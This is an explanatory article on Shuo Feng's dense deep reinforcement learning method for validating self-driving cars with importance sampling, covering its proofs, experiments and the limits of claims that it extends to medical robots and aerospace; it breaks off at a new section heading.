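# Shuo Feng's claims about validating safety-critical AI beyond driving, and their reception

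## What Feng claimed and how the method works

Dense deep reinforcement learning (D2RL) is a method for testing self-driving cars in simulated traffic where dangerous moments occur far more often than on real roads. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and five colleagues described it in *Nature* in March 2023. In the accompanying University of Michigan Engineering press release, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, Feng said the method "will unlock the potential of AI" for validating safety-critical autonomous systems, and gave self-driving cars, medical robotics and aerospace systems as examples. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage, and validating it means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use. Feng also expected D2RL to speed up the training of such systems, with testing and training each helping the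 other.

Feng studied automation at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was a researcher at the University of Michigan from 2019 to 2022, and then returned to Tsinghua's automation department, where he has been an associate professor since 2025, according to his staff profile, *封硕* (his name in Chinese). Liu is a professor of civil engineering at Michigan and directs Mcity, the university's test track for automated vehicles. All the experiments in their *Nature* paper were about driving.

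### Why crashes are hard to measure

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from the figure that the average American driver crashes about twice in every million miles. Crashes this rare make it slow to measure a car's safety by driving it and counting its crashes, because the precision of a crash rate depends on how many crashes the testers have seen, however many miles they have covered. Feng and colleagues stop a test when the relative half-width (half the width of the 90% confidence interval, divided by the estimate) falls to 0.3. For rare, independent events, this is roughly 1.645 divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so reaching 0.3 takes about thirty crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would need some 16 million miles to have that many. Fatal crashes happen about once per 100 million miles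 at the human level, so thirty of those would take three billion miles. A developer who changes the software then has to start the test again.

Simulation removes the danger and much of the expense of testing, but on its own it doesn't make crashes less rare. The group built its simulated traffic from recorded driving, so that the other cars, called background vehicles, behave as real drivers do. The group calls this the naturalistic driving environment, or more plainly, a naturalistic model. Because the model is faithful to ordinary traffic, crashes are rare in it too. In one highway set-up, the car under test crashed about once in six million simulated drives of 400 metres.

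D2RL relies on an old statistical technique, importance sampling, to get round this. The testers make dangerous behaviour more common than it should be, and afterwards count each resulting crash for less than one. Suppose that in some situation a normal driver would cut in front of the test car once in 10,000 times, and the testers raise the chance to one in ten. A crash that follows from the cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the background vehicle holds back instead, the drive counts for slightly more than one, since holding back has become a little less likely than it would normally be. Written out, the estimated crash rate over *n* simulated drives is

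$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *x* is everything the background vehicles did in a drive, *C* is 1 if the drive ended in a crash and 0 if not, *P* is the probability of that behaviour in the naturalistic model, and *q* is its probability in the altered traffic. The fraction *P*/*q* is the weight. In the highway set-up just mentioned, the altered traffic produced a crash about once in 310 drives, and the average crash carried a weight of about one twenty-thousandth.

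An estimate made this way is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, provided the testers never rule out any behaviour that could lead to a crash. Feng and colleagues define "right" as agreement with the naturalistic model, so any error in how the model represents normal traffic carries over into the estimate.

The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for every moment at which the testers changed the odds. If they changed the odds for every vehicle at every tenth of a second, the product would vary so much between drives that the average would take a very long time to settle. So the background vehicles drive normally nearly all the time, and only "selected vehicles at selected moments" do anything hostile. Wherever the odds stay normal, the ratio is exactly 1 and adds no noise. The group had already tried such sparse interference in a 2021 paper, using hand-written rules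 to choose the moments. D2RL added a neural network that learns to choose them.

### What the network learns, and from what

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more of it. Here the training changes how the background traffic behaves and leaves the car under test unchanged. At each moment, a separate formula called the criticality measure estimates how likely a crash is within about the next second and identifies the most threatening background vehicle and its most threatening manoeuvre. The network then outputs the probability that the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre.

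For the simpler task of generating examples of accidents, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for causing crashes. To measure a crash rate, they gave it zero for a drive without a crash and a penalty for a drive with one, and the penalty grows with the weights. Heavily weighted crashes are those that the altered traffic produces too rarely for how much they matter to the crash rate, and they make the estimate unstable. A network that keeps the penalty small therefore produces traffic from which testers can estimate the crash rate in few drives, though it may not be the traffic with the most crashes. Feng and colleagues call this reward "generic" and applicable to other problems of estimating rare events. This is one of the few places where they tie the wider claim to a particular part of the method.

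Rarity also makes such a network hard to train. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explaining that the events of interest are so rare that most of the available data contain almost no information about them. A neural network improves by using a batch of examples to work out how to adjust its parameters. When only one example in a million has any bearing on crashes, the other 999,999 add noise that hides the useful signal, so more data of the same kind helps very slowly.

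The word "dense" refers to how D2RL condenses its training data. It removes every moment at which nothing the background vehicles do could change the chance of a crash, then joins the remaining critical states as though they had followed directly on one another. In one published example, a car ahead and to the right cuts in, and the test car brakes. Nothing important happens for 2.8 seconds, or 28 simulation steps. Then a car behind and to the right changes lane and the two collide. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to trace the crash back through all 28 steps to the cut-in that set it up, while D2RL deletes those steps and so places the cut-in right next to its consequence. In that accident-generating task, D2RL deleted 99.3% of all steps. The same learning algorithm made no progress on the full data. The authors also prove that, under stated conditions, the deletion reduces noise without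 shifting the result.

### How the wider claim developed

The claim that D2RL matters for medicine or aviation could mean that those fields have the same statistical problem as driving, that the method could be adapted to them, or that people there already use it. These claims need very different evidence. Feng and Liu began with the first of these, the shared problem.

In their 2022 preprint, posted in July and revised in September, Feng and his co-author wrote that the curse of rarity occurs "ubiquitously" in safety-critical systems, and they named medical diagnosis and aerospace. Their medical example was the detection of rare diseases. They called rarity one critical reason why Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, had disappointed, but supported this with only a single magazine article and no analysis of their own. Their aerospace example was the checking of aircraft collision-avoidance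 systems, for which they cited a 2015 paper on stress-testing such systems. The aerospace example is closer to driving, because a collision-avoidance system, like a car, has to respond over time to other traffic, which a tester can simulate. A program that reads patient records has no background traffic to control. Both examples are reasonable evidence of a common difficulty, and in 2022 the two used them for little more than that. They proposed training on the rare events alone as one possible remedy, and warned that how to define those events depends on the problem.

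In the *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues replaced the earlier example of medical diagnosis with medical robots. They did not explain the change, but it brought the medical example closer to what D2RL does, since a robot acts step by step and its surroundings respond. They mention medical robots and aerospace systems twice. In the introduction, they write that rarity, combined with the number of variables, has held back AI in these fields, and they cite one article, by the engineer Missy Cummings, on the maturity of AI in safety-critical settings. In the closing discussion, they write that D2RL "opens the door" to validating such systems, without a citation or a worked case. They suggest that reachability analysis, which computes the situations a system could get into from where it is now, might help to identify critical states in systems other than cars, but they leave that for further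 investigation.

The wording became firmer between the accepted manuscript and the published paper. According to the manuscript's abstract, D2RL opens the door to "accelerated testing and training with other safety-critical autonomous systems". According to the abstract printed in *Nature*, it "will enable" them. The reported results are the same in both. In the press release, Feng used the similarly firm "will unlock", but on training he said more cautiously that the work opens the door.

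Feng gives his shortest description of the idea in a Tsinghua University feature, *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles*. "It's essentially AI against AI," he says, meaning that one AI system tests another. His university probably published the feature in mid-2023, since Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research papers, lists a Tsinghua post about the work from 17 June of that year. The feature also names drones, planes and "android type robots" as possible uses, but these are the writer's words, not a quotation from Feng. When Feng discusses who might use such research, he talks only about cars. He says manufacturers, governments and third parties such as insurers will "ultimately decide" whether the vehicles are ready for large-scale use, and customers need more confidence in them. The writer adds that it remains to be seen how far national testing authorities will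 accept the method in place of real-world tests. The phrase "AI against AI" also appears in the citation for a 2023 award, Innovators Under 35's *Shuo Feng*, which describes the work only as a way of testing vehicles.

In June 2024, *Nature Communications* published a revised version of the preprint as a comment, with narrower claims about other fields. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) hope that their formulation will help "other safety-critical autonomous systems", but they name none and no longer mention Watson for Oncology, rare diseases or aircraft. They present D2RL as a significant step towards addressing the curse of rarity in the validation of self-driving cars. They also write that theory to guide the use of rare-event data is still lacking, and that the definition of a critical event will vary even from one driving task to another. This is much more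 guarded than "will enable", though Liu and Feng also led the *Nature* paper.

The training half of the 2023 claim has since advanced for cars. The *Nature* paper left training with near misses to future study. A follow-up with Feng as first author, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, applies dense learning to the driving software itself. Dense learning is the group's broader term for training only on rare, informative data. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the test vehicle's safety performance improved by 90%.

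The strongest statement about a field other than driving is in Feng's staff profile at Tsinghua University. In the version online in August 2026, Tsinghua presents the curse of rarity as a theory of "Physical AI", a term for AI that acts in the world through machines such as vehicles and robots. It describes a progression from "AI tests AI" to "AI trains AI", and says the results have been widely applied in self-driving cars, humanoid robots and other fields. A copy from December 2025 already had the same wording. The profile gives no support for this claim of actual use, and names no robot, company or trial. None of the 23 publications on the page mentions humanoid robots in its title. Twenty-two have titles about vehicles or driving, and the other refers to "intelligent systems" in general. There may well be industrial work that never reached a journal, but readers can't check this from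 the profile.

The profile does not mention medical robots or aerospace systems, the two examples from 2023. It does list a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, running from 2025 to 2028, for research led by Feng on the theory and methods of accelerated testing for intelligent safety-critical systems. The grant's title is not limited to cars, and it suggests that two years after the *Nature* paper Feng thought the general version of the method still had to be worked out.

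## What the proofs show and what another field would need

Feng and colleagues describe two different results as "unbiased". One is Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper, which concerns the training of the network that directs the background vehicles. The other is the importance-sampling formula that testers use to calculate the crash rate at the end. Neither depends on anything specific to cars, so both would hold in any field that met their conditions.

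### Theorem 1 and the training of the network

To adjust the network's parameters, written θ, the training program estimates the gradient, the direction of change that should raise the reward. For a single simulation step, the usual estimate is

$$g=\hat{Q}(s,a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

where *s* is the state of the traffic, *a* is the action taken, π is the probability that the network gave to that action, and *Q̂* estimates the reward to come. D2RL keeps *g* when the state is critical and sets it to zero otherwise. For the purposes of the proof, Feng and colleagues define a state as uncritical if every possible action leads to the same expected reward. They prove three properties of the trimmed estimate:

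$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{dense}}]=\mathbb{E}[g],\qquad \mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{dense}}]\le \mathrm{Var}[g],\qquad \mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{dense}}]\le \rho\,\mathrm{Var}[g]$$

where ρ is the share of states that are critical.

The averages agree because the deleted steps added only noise, which averages to zero. In an uncritical state the expected reward is the same whatever the action, so averaging *g* over all the actions gives that reward multiplied by the sum of the changes in the actions' probabilities. Probabilities add up to one, so their changes add up to zero.

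The last inequality also assumes that the size of *g* squared is independent of whether the state is critical. Feng and colleagues argue that this holds early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. It is harder to defend later, once the network has begun to learn which states matter. They deduced their figure of a 99.3% cut in variance for the accident-generating task from this inequality and the share of steps deleted.

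In their 2024 comment, Liu and Feng prove a version for deep learning in general, which covers networks that classify images or records as well as those that learn by reward. They divide the training data into a common set *A* and a rare set *B*, and write *Y* for the gradient from one example. If the common data contribute nothing on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\cdot \mathbb{I}_A\,]=0$$

then the rare data alone give the same average gradient, with no more variance. With the independence assumption added, the variance on the full data is at least 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is now the share of examples in *B*. If one example in a million belongs to *B*, that is a factor of a million.

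This general theorem is the best mathematical support for the wider claim, but nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting its condition on *A*. In the 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng give the example of a car in training, which has to learn from near misses as well as crashes, so crash data alone would be the wrong *B*. They later add that in practice the contribution of *A* need not be zero, only far smaller than that of *B*. If it is not zero, the two averages agree only approximately.

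### The crash-rate formula and its condition

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average because the altered probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,C(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_x P(x)\,C(x)$$

The left side is the average weighted result in the altered traffic, and the right side is the crash rate in the naturalistic model. The cancellation works only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every drive that could happen in the naturalistic model and end in a crash. Even a badly trained network leaves the test's average correct, though it makes the test slow.

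A missed critical state therefore has different effects in training and in testing. In training, D2RL deletes a moment that carried information, so the gradient is no longer right on average and the network doesn't learn to create danger there. In testing, if the background vehicles drive normally at that moment, crashes can still follow at their natural, very low frequency, and the formula still holds. If the altered traffic rules out the behaviour that leads to a crash, that crash is missing from the estimate however long the test runs. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues keep the probability of the hostile manoeuvre between 0.001 and 0.999, and leave the vehicle's other manoeuvres in their normal proportions.

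They also found that a network that learns from the traffic it generates can improve its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate, because it loses points only when a crash occurs. When they trained a network this way, its tests underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training data under a fixed rule, with a 1% chance of the hostile manoeuvre throughout. Anyone who adapts D2RL to another system would have to find an equivalent rule.

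### A worked example

In an invented example, another car cuts in during 1 of every 10,000 simulated drives, 1 cut-in in 100 causes a crash, and nothing else causes crashes. The crash rate is then one in a million. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier use of importance sampling on driving software. It gives the rule that the number of plain tests needed grows in proportion to one over the failure probability. Here, estimating the crash rate with a relative half-width of 0.3 at 90% confidence takes about 30 million plain drives.

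Now suppose testers force a cut-in during half the drives. Each of those drives has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, which is 0.0002. In 6,000 drives there will be about 3,000 cut-ins and 30 crashes. After weighting, the 30 crashes count as 0.006 of a crash, and dividing that by 6,000 again gives one in a million. The estimate is as precise as before, with one five-thousandth as many drives.

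Now suppose the testers have overlooked another danger. In 1 of every 10,000 drives the car ahead brakes hard, and 1 time in 100 this also causes a crash, so the true crash rate is two in a million. The testers leave braking at its normal frequency. Braking crashes remain possible, so the formula's condition holds. But if 1,000 teams each ran 6,000 drives, about 997 of them would report roughly one in a million, half the true rate, with confidence intervals that showed no sign of a problem. The other three would each see a braking crash with a weight of about 2, and would report more than 300 in a million. The method is still unbiased, because that requires only that the average over all 1,000 teams be correct.

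Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling can underestimate the failure probability of learning-based systems whose workings testers can't inspect, with no diagnostic sign of the error. Their method trains a neural network to map the dangerous region and aims to bound the failure probability.

More testing can't correct an error in the model of normal conditions. In the earlier example with cut-ins alone, if cut-ins occur in 3 of every 10,000 drives on real roads, the true crash rate is three in a million, but more testing only brings the estimate closer to one in a million. O'Kelly and colleagues make the general point that the probability of a rare event is meaningful only if testers can estimate how often each situation occurs under normal conditions.

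Feng's group has since put this into a formula. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, consider AI that controls a physical machine, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. Feng proposed the idea and supervised the work. For situations that formal proof can't cover, they show that a system's true failure rate is below a limit *L* if

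$$\hat{p}+e_{\text{sampling}}+e_{\text{system}}+e_{\text{environment}}<L$$

Here *p̂* is the failure rate found in simulation. The three error terms come from the limited number of tests, from differences between the simulated and real machine, and from differences between the simulated and real environment. In the example, *p̂* is one in a million and the environment error is two in a million. D2RL and importance sampling reduce only the error from the limited number of tests. He and colleagues describe the other two as difficult to calculate and suggest methods that researchers might try.

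Some of the limits they quote are very strict. For aircraft, the limit is one failure in a billion flight hours, so waiting for thirty failures would take 30 billion hours. The limit for a robot that handles objects is one failure in 10,000 items, which plain testing could check.

### What a new field must supply

To use D2RL on another kind of system, testers would need:

- a probability model of normal conditions, so that they can calculate the weights
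- something in the system's surroundings that they can control and that affects the risk
- a measure that picks out critical states
- a failure event that a computer can recognise
- a simulator fast enough for both training and testing (Feng and colleagues trained their network on 500 processor cores).

A diagnostic system that reads a scan once and gives an answer has nothing around it for testers to control and no sequence of steps to shorten. Testers could still include rare kinds of patient more often than they occur and weight the results, but that is importance sampling without D2RL, and they would need to know how common each kind of patient is. The general theorem does not justify training on rare cases alone either. A classifier learns from healthy patients what it should not flag, so healthy cases contribute to the gradient, and a network that saw only sick patients would learn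 to call everyone sick. D2RL would suit a system that orders one test after another while the patient's condition changes.

Researchers have other statistical tools for AI that doesn't operate in physical surroundings. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in image classifiers and language models. For a language model, it estimates how likely each turn of conversation is to breach safety policy, given the fraction of users who are hostile. That fraction takes the place of the traffic model. *SCARCE* uses subset simulation, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. Experts usually design the intermediate steps by hand, but *SCARCE* learns them from data.

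With a surgical robot, testers could control how the tissue moves, when bleeding starts or when the surgeon's hand slips. A simulator can detect a cut blood vessel but would miss an infection that appears a week after the operation. The probability model is probably the hardest part, because someone would have to record how often each of these things happens across many patients and surgeons. Feng's group could do this for traffic using large driving datasets. He and colleagues suggest that testers could treat human behaviour as deliberately hostile, within reasonable limits. This would give a cautious worst case rather than the failure rate in normal use.

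Aircraft collision avoidance already has nearly everything on the list. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend. Their model of normal flight came from extensive radar data on US airspace. They could control the pilots' manoeuvres, and they counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their simulator ran the prototype software itself. They had no measure of critical states, but the distance between the aircraft and their closing speed would be natural starting points.

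Even so, D2RL might save less work here than the rarity of mid-air collisions suggests. Lee and colleagues quote a near-collision rate for ACAS X of about 3.6 in 10,000 over some 75 million simulated encounters. At that rate, plain sampling would reach a relative half-width of 0.3 in about 83,000 encounters. Near-collisions are this frequent because each simulation begins with aircraft already near each other and leaves out the hours of flight when no other aircraft is close. A very large saving would need a much rarer event or a simulation of whole flights.

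### Work outside driving

No published study appears to use D2RL to validate a drone, an aircraft, a medical robot or a humanoid robot. The closest work is a conference paper from Feng's own group, included in his Tsinghua University publication list. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to predict from a system's current state whether it is about to fail. They use two standard simulated tasks, a rocket landing on the moon and a two-legged walker crossing obstacles. Non-critical states outnumber critical ones by about 12,600 to 1 in the lander's training data and 15,600 to 1 in the walker's.

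Their program first discards obviously harmless states and then trains a classifier on the rest. Finally, it adjusts the classifier's last layers by dense reinforcement learning, using only the episodes that ended in failure. For the lander, this last stage raised the share of non-critical states correctly identified from 98.41% to 99.06%, and of critical states from 99.13% to 99.18%. For the walker, the share rose from 88.72% to 91.66% for non-critical states and from 90.12% to 93.09% for critical states.

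Dense learning helped on both tasks, but the events are so rare that even a small error rate means many false alarms. At the proportions in the training data, the final lander model would raise about 118 false alarms for every critical state, down from about 200 before the dense stage. The walker model would raise about 1,300. It would also miss 7% of the critical states, and Feng and colleagues require the identified set to cover them all. Bai and colleagues offer another field a way to learn a measure of critical states from data where no ready-made formula exists. They do not use it to estimate how often the lander or the walker fails.

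Work on humanoid robots has independently run into the same rarity problem. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a full-size robot to protect itself when it falls, cutting peak contact forces by 68.3%. Its conclusion notes that the useful learning signal comes only in the brief moments of collision, while most of the fall provides very little. This is close to Liu and Feng's description of the curse of rarity, but *SafeFall* does not use D2RL, and it aims to limit damage, not measure a failure rate. Feng's profile lists a national project on unmanned systems and intelligent equipment from 2026 to 2029, so results on other machines may follow.

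In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) use importance sampling to estimate how likely a simulated two-legged robot is to fall when pushed. They also ran Feng's 2021 driving method, the forerunner of D2RL, 100 times on the same simulated car and got 100 different crash rates, after widely varying numbers of tests. Estimates from random samples normally vary, and each one may still have its stated precision. But a testing body may need two laboratories to reach the same figure for the same robot. Capito and colleagues therefore build on a form of rounding that makes repeated tests very likely to give the same number.

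Aviation safety work used reinforcement learning well before D2RL. The program that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X earned a reward for causing a near collision, and a larger one if the pilots' behaviour was likely. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the aircraft simulator was too complicated to control in every detail, so the program chose the seeds for its random-number generators instead. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often such events occur in flight. In one case, three aircraft received conflicting messages and all got the same instruction, so they drew closer without separating in height. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

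Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found 28 such sequences, and 39 in the reverse search for cases where only TCAS failed. They passed their results to the ACAS X development team, so their work was put to real use in an aviation programme, which has yet to be shown for D2RL.

Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel applied the same search to a simulated ferry's collision avoidance in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*. A thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Validation of marine collision avoidance systems using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to compare two avoidance strategies on the passenger ferry milliAmpere. For drones, *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) uses deep reinforcement learning to choose the drone's own flight commands,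 whereas D2RL controls the traffic around the vehicle. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) is closer to the idea of critical states because it concentrates its tests on the states where a decision matters most. In a simulated drone task, it found unsafe behaviour at the two strongest of five wind-noise settings. It could check all of the task's roughly 25,500 states, but a highway full of cars has far too many states to check this way.

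Aerospace researchers have also worked on estimating the failure rate itself. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018), by Romani de Oliveira and Musiak at Boeing, combines a rare-event simulation method with a search algorithm to assess autonomous aircraft. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) is meant for systems such as runway detection and automatic landing. It uses earlier results to select each new test because the simulators take a lot of computation to run. The work most similar to D2RL is probably *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), which uses reinforcement learning to estimate the probability of rare events in systems that make a series of decisions. It appeared four months before the *Nature* paper.

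## What the driving experiments measured and left out

In 2023 Feng and colleagues used D2RL for two tasks: finding ways to crash a simulated car, and measuring how often a car would crash in normal traffic. For the first task, they simulated 400 metres of three-lane highway and used the network to control the eight background vehicles nearest to the test car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes to the left or right, or use one of 31 accelerations, so the eight vehicles had about 1.4 trillion possible combinations of actions at each step. The network's reward was 20 points for a crash and zero otherwise.

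D2RL discarded 99.3% of all steps, including every step of the 80.5% of drives that contained no critical state. In one crash it produced, three vehicles boxed the car in. One cut in from the right, another moved across from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right. D2RL succeeded where the same algorithm failed on the full data, which is good evidence that discarding uncritical data can make learning possible, although the comparison covers only one algorithm and one road. The experiment does not show how likely such crashes are, because the network could make drivers do things that real drivers almost never do.

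### Crash rates in simulation

Measuring a crash rate is harder, because the estimate has to match the rate under the naturalistic model. The table shows how many tests are needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3. A test is one drive of the stated length or, on the tracks, roughly one lap.

| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests with D2RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
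| Three-lane highway, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| American Center for Mobility (track) | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Mcity (track) | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The 25 km trips are about as long as an average American commute. They need far fewer tests than the 400-metre drives, but each test is longer. In normal traffic on the three-lane highway, the total distance is about 40 million kilometres for both short and long drives. With D2RL, it is about 18,000 km for short drives and 45,000 km for long ones, probably because a long trip has more moments at which the testers change the odds, so the weights vary more from trip to trip. The method still works on complete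 journeys, and the authors had criticised earlier methods for being limited to short segments with few other road users.

For the two-lane highway, the group also checked the result against normal traffic. They ran 234 million drives in normal traffic, which implies about 37 crashes at the crash rate they report. The altered traffic produced roughly 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million drives, and after weighting, the two crash rates agreed. This is a fair test of the overall crash rate. Feng and colleagues also say that the types and severities of crash match "within the evaluation precision", but 37 crashes provide little data on each type. A type that made up a fifth of them would have only about seven crashes, enough to estimate its rate to within about 60%.

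They then put a second simulated car, with different driving software, into the same altered traffic without retraining the network. The method again gave an accurate estimate, about 1,000 times faster than plain testing. Such transfer could let one test environment serve many manufacturers' cars, but later work from the same group found that it can fail.

### The track tests

The physical tests used a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility, a proving ground in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on the urban roads of Mcity. The other traffic existed only in a simulator, which held a digital copy of each track. The car sent its position to the simulator by radio, and the simulator sent back the positions of the virtual vehicles. The delay averaged 33 milliseconds, during which a car at highway speed travels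 about a metre.

For 156 laps to give the required precision, at least one in six must have ended in a virtual crash. The comparison figure of 25 million laps was calculated, since nobody could drive that many. For the same reason, the track tests have no result from normal traffic to compare with the estimate, although the two-lane highway simulation did.

The traffic was also simpler than in the main simulations. The group expected to need around 10,000 laps with the full naturalistic model, which they describe as a significant effort for an academic team. So they built the virtual drivers from two standard formulas with added randomness, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes. The paper's headline gain is 1,000 to 100,000 times, but only the track tests reach the top of that range. The gain for the data-based highway model is between about 900 and 2,300 times.

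The crash rate needs the same caution. Twenty-five million laps implies roughly 1.2 crashes per million laps, or one every two million miles. Comparing that rate with human drivers' would mean little, because the car met simplified traffic on one highway loop and was given the other vehicles' positions instead of having to detect them. The authors do not make the comparison, which would make the university research car appear about four times safer than the average American driver.

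That last point limits what the tests can show about perception, the part of a driving system that works out what is around the car. The Lincoln carried cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and the team drew virtual cars into the camera picture, with optional rain, snow and fog. But the driving software took the positions of those cars from the radio messages, and the Lincoln's own position from high-accuracy satellite positioning and a detailed map. A camera error, such as mistaking a lorry for the sky, therefore could not have caused a crash. The tests did exercise the planning software and the real steering and brakes, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues claiming evidence only about the car's "behavioral competency".

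Perception can be tested in the same way. *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process* (2024) describes simulated traffic in which a background vehicle takes its manoeuvre from a trained model when in a critical state and from the standard distribution otherwise. D2RL uses the same arrangement, but the purpose here is to make perception fail more often.

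### What the tests held constant

Feng and colleagues refer to a scheme that sorts everything a self-driving car might meet into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Their experiments varied only road geometry and moving objects, and the moving objects were all vehicles. They say testers could add other layers, such as weather, by collecting large amounts of data on normal conditions and drawing on expert knowledge of those fields. This seems realistic for driver behaviour on wet roads, but testing the effect of fog on a camera would take more than traffic data, and the car would have to use its camera during the test.

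To keep the training short, the network in the crash-rate experiments also made only one background vehicle hostile at any moment, while the others drove normally. A crash that needs two drivers to do something unusual at the same instant, like the boxing-in crash from the first task, stays nearly as rare as in ordinary traffic, and a short test will probably miss it. The authors call the extension to several hostile vehicles "straightforward". It may well be easy to program, but each extra vehicle adds another ratio to the weight of a drive, which adds noise.

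They also discuss formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. They say these methods still face several major challenges and that combining them with D2RL deserves further study. None of the 2023 experiments tested this combination.

### How realistic the traffic is

Everything above measures agreement with the naturalistic model. Feng and colleagues also write that results in the model can represent a car's safety in the real world, because the model comes entirely from recorded driving. Whether the results can do so depends on how well recordings of ordinary driving can predict crashes.

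Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) developed the highway model in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, which a journal published in 2025. They used about 8,200 hours of driving from two University of Michigan programmes, limited to dry roads, daylight and speeds of 20 to 40 metres per second (45 to 90 miles per hour). They counted how often drivers took each action in each situation, such as braking by a certain amount at a given speed and distance from the car in front. A simulated driver in the same situation picks an action at random in those proportions.

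Small errors in the proportions build up as the simulation runs. If the simulated gaps between cars are slightly too regular, after several steps the model can produce far too few dangerous gaps, and the crash rate comes out too low. Yan and colleagues therefore calculated the model's long-run mix of speeds and distances and adjusted the simulated drivers' behaviour until this mix matched the recordings.

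That is a sensible correction for ordinary driving, but the recordings can't have contained many crashes. At those speeds, 8,200 hours of driving covers between 370,000 and 730,000 miles, a distance in which average American drivers would have about one crash. The model's crash rate is therefore mostly extrapolated from uneventful driving, so the curse of rarity affects building the traffic model as well as testing the car.

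The group's next traffic model addressed this. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) modelled a busy Ann Arbor two-lane roundabout with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on vehicle movements recorded by roadside sensors. It reproduced normal driving well, but they report that such a network on its own makes vehicles crash unrealistically often. So they added a component that checks for impending collisions. When it finds one, it usually has a second network steer the vehicles to safety, but with a certain probability it lets the dangerous behaviour go ahead.

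The finished model had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, against 1.21 at the real roundabout. The group had adjusted the probability of letting a collision happen to fit the real crash rate and mix of crash types, so the match shows that the adjustment worked and can't count as a successful prediction. The model also closely matched real near misses, measured by the distance between vehicles and by the time between one leaving a spot and another entering it. This is better evidence, since neither measure appears in the published description of the adjustment.

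The adjustment also needs a record of real crashes, which the group had for Ann Arbor in police reports from 2016 to 2020. They modelled a second roundabout, in Germany, but checked only normal driving there. For larger areas, they suggest using learned models at junctions and simple rules on the roads between them. They tested this on one intersection joined to one roundabout, and the traffic the model had to reproduce came from another simulator rather than from real roads. Yan and colleagues add that people may drive differently near an automated car, which can't be learned from recordings of human traffic alone.

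*Towards Interactive Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024), from a separate group at Tongji University, argues that traffic built from behavioural models often has drivers who are too cautious and avoid collisions, and leaves out the high-risk situations that a test most needs. It doesn't test the Michigan models. The criticism applies most to the track experiments, whose virtual drivers were based on formulas of this kind. The simulator's default drivers are designed never to crash, so Feng's group added randomness, but how much randomness is realistic again depends on rare events.

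Feng is still researching realism. The publication list at Tsinghua University includes a 2025 paper on building test environments from "implicit distributions" of traffic behaviour. An implicit distribution is one that a program can draw examples from without being able to state their probabilities. Many neural traffic models are like this. Importance sampling is hard to use with them because its weights depend on those probabilities. Another 2025 paper on the list concerns critical situations involving pedestrians, whom the 2023 tests left out. Feng also leads a national project, from 2025 to 2028, on generating traffic models and speeding up tests for Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing.

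### Testing cars that behave differently

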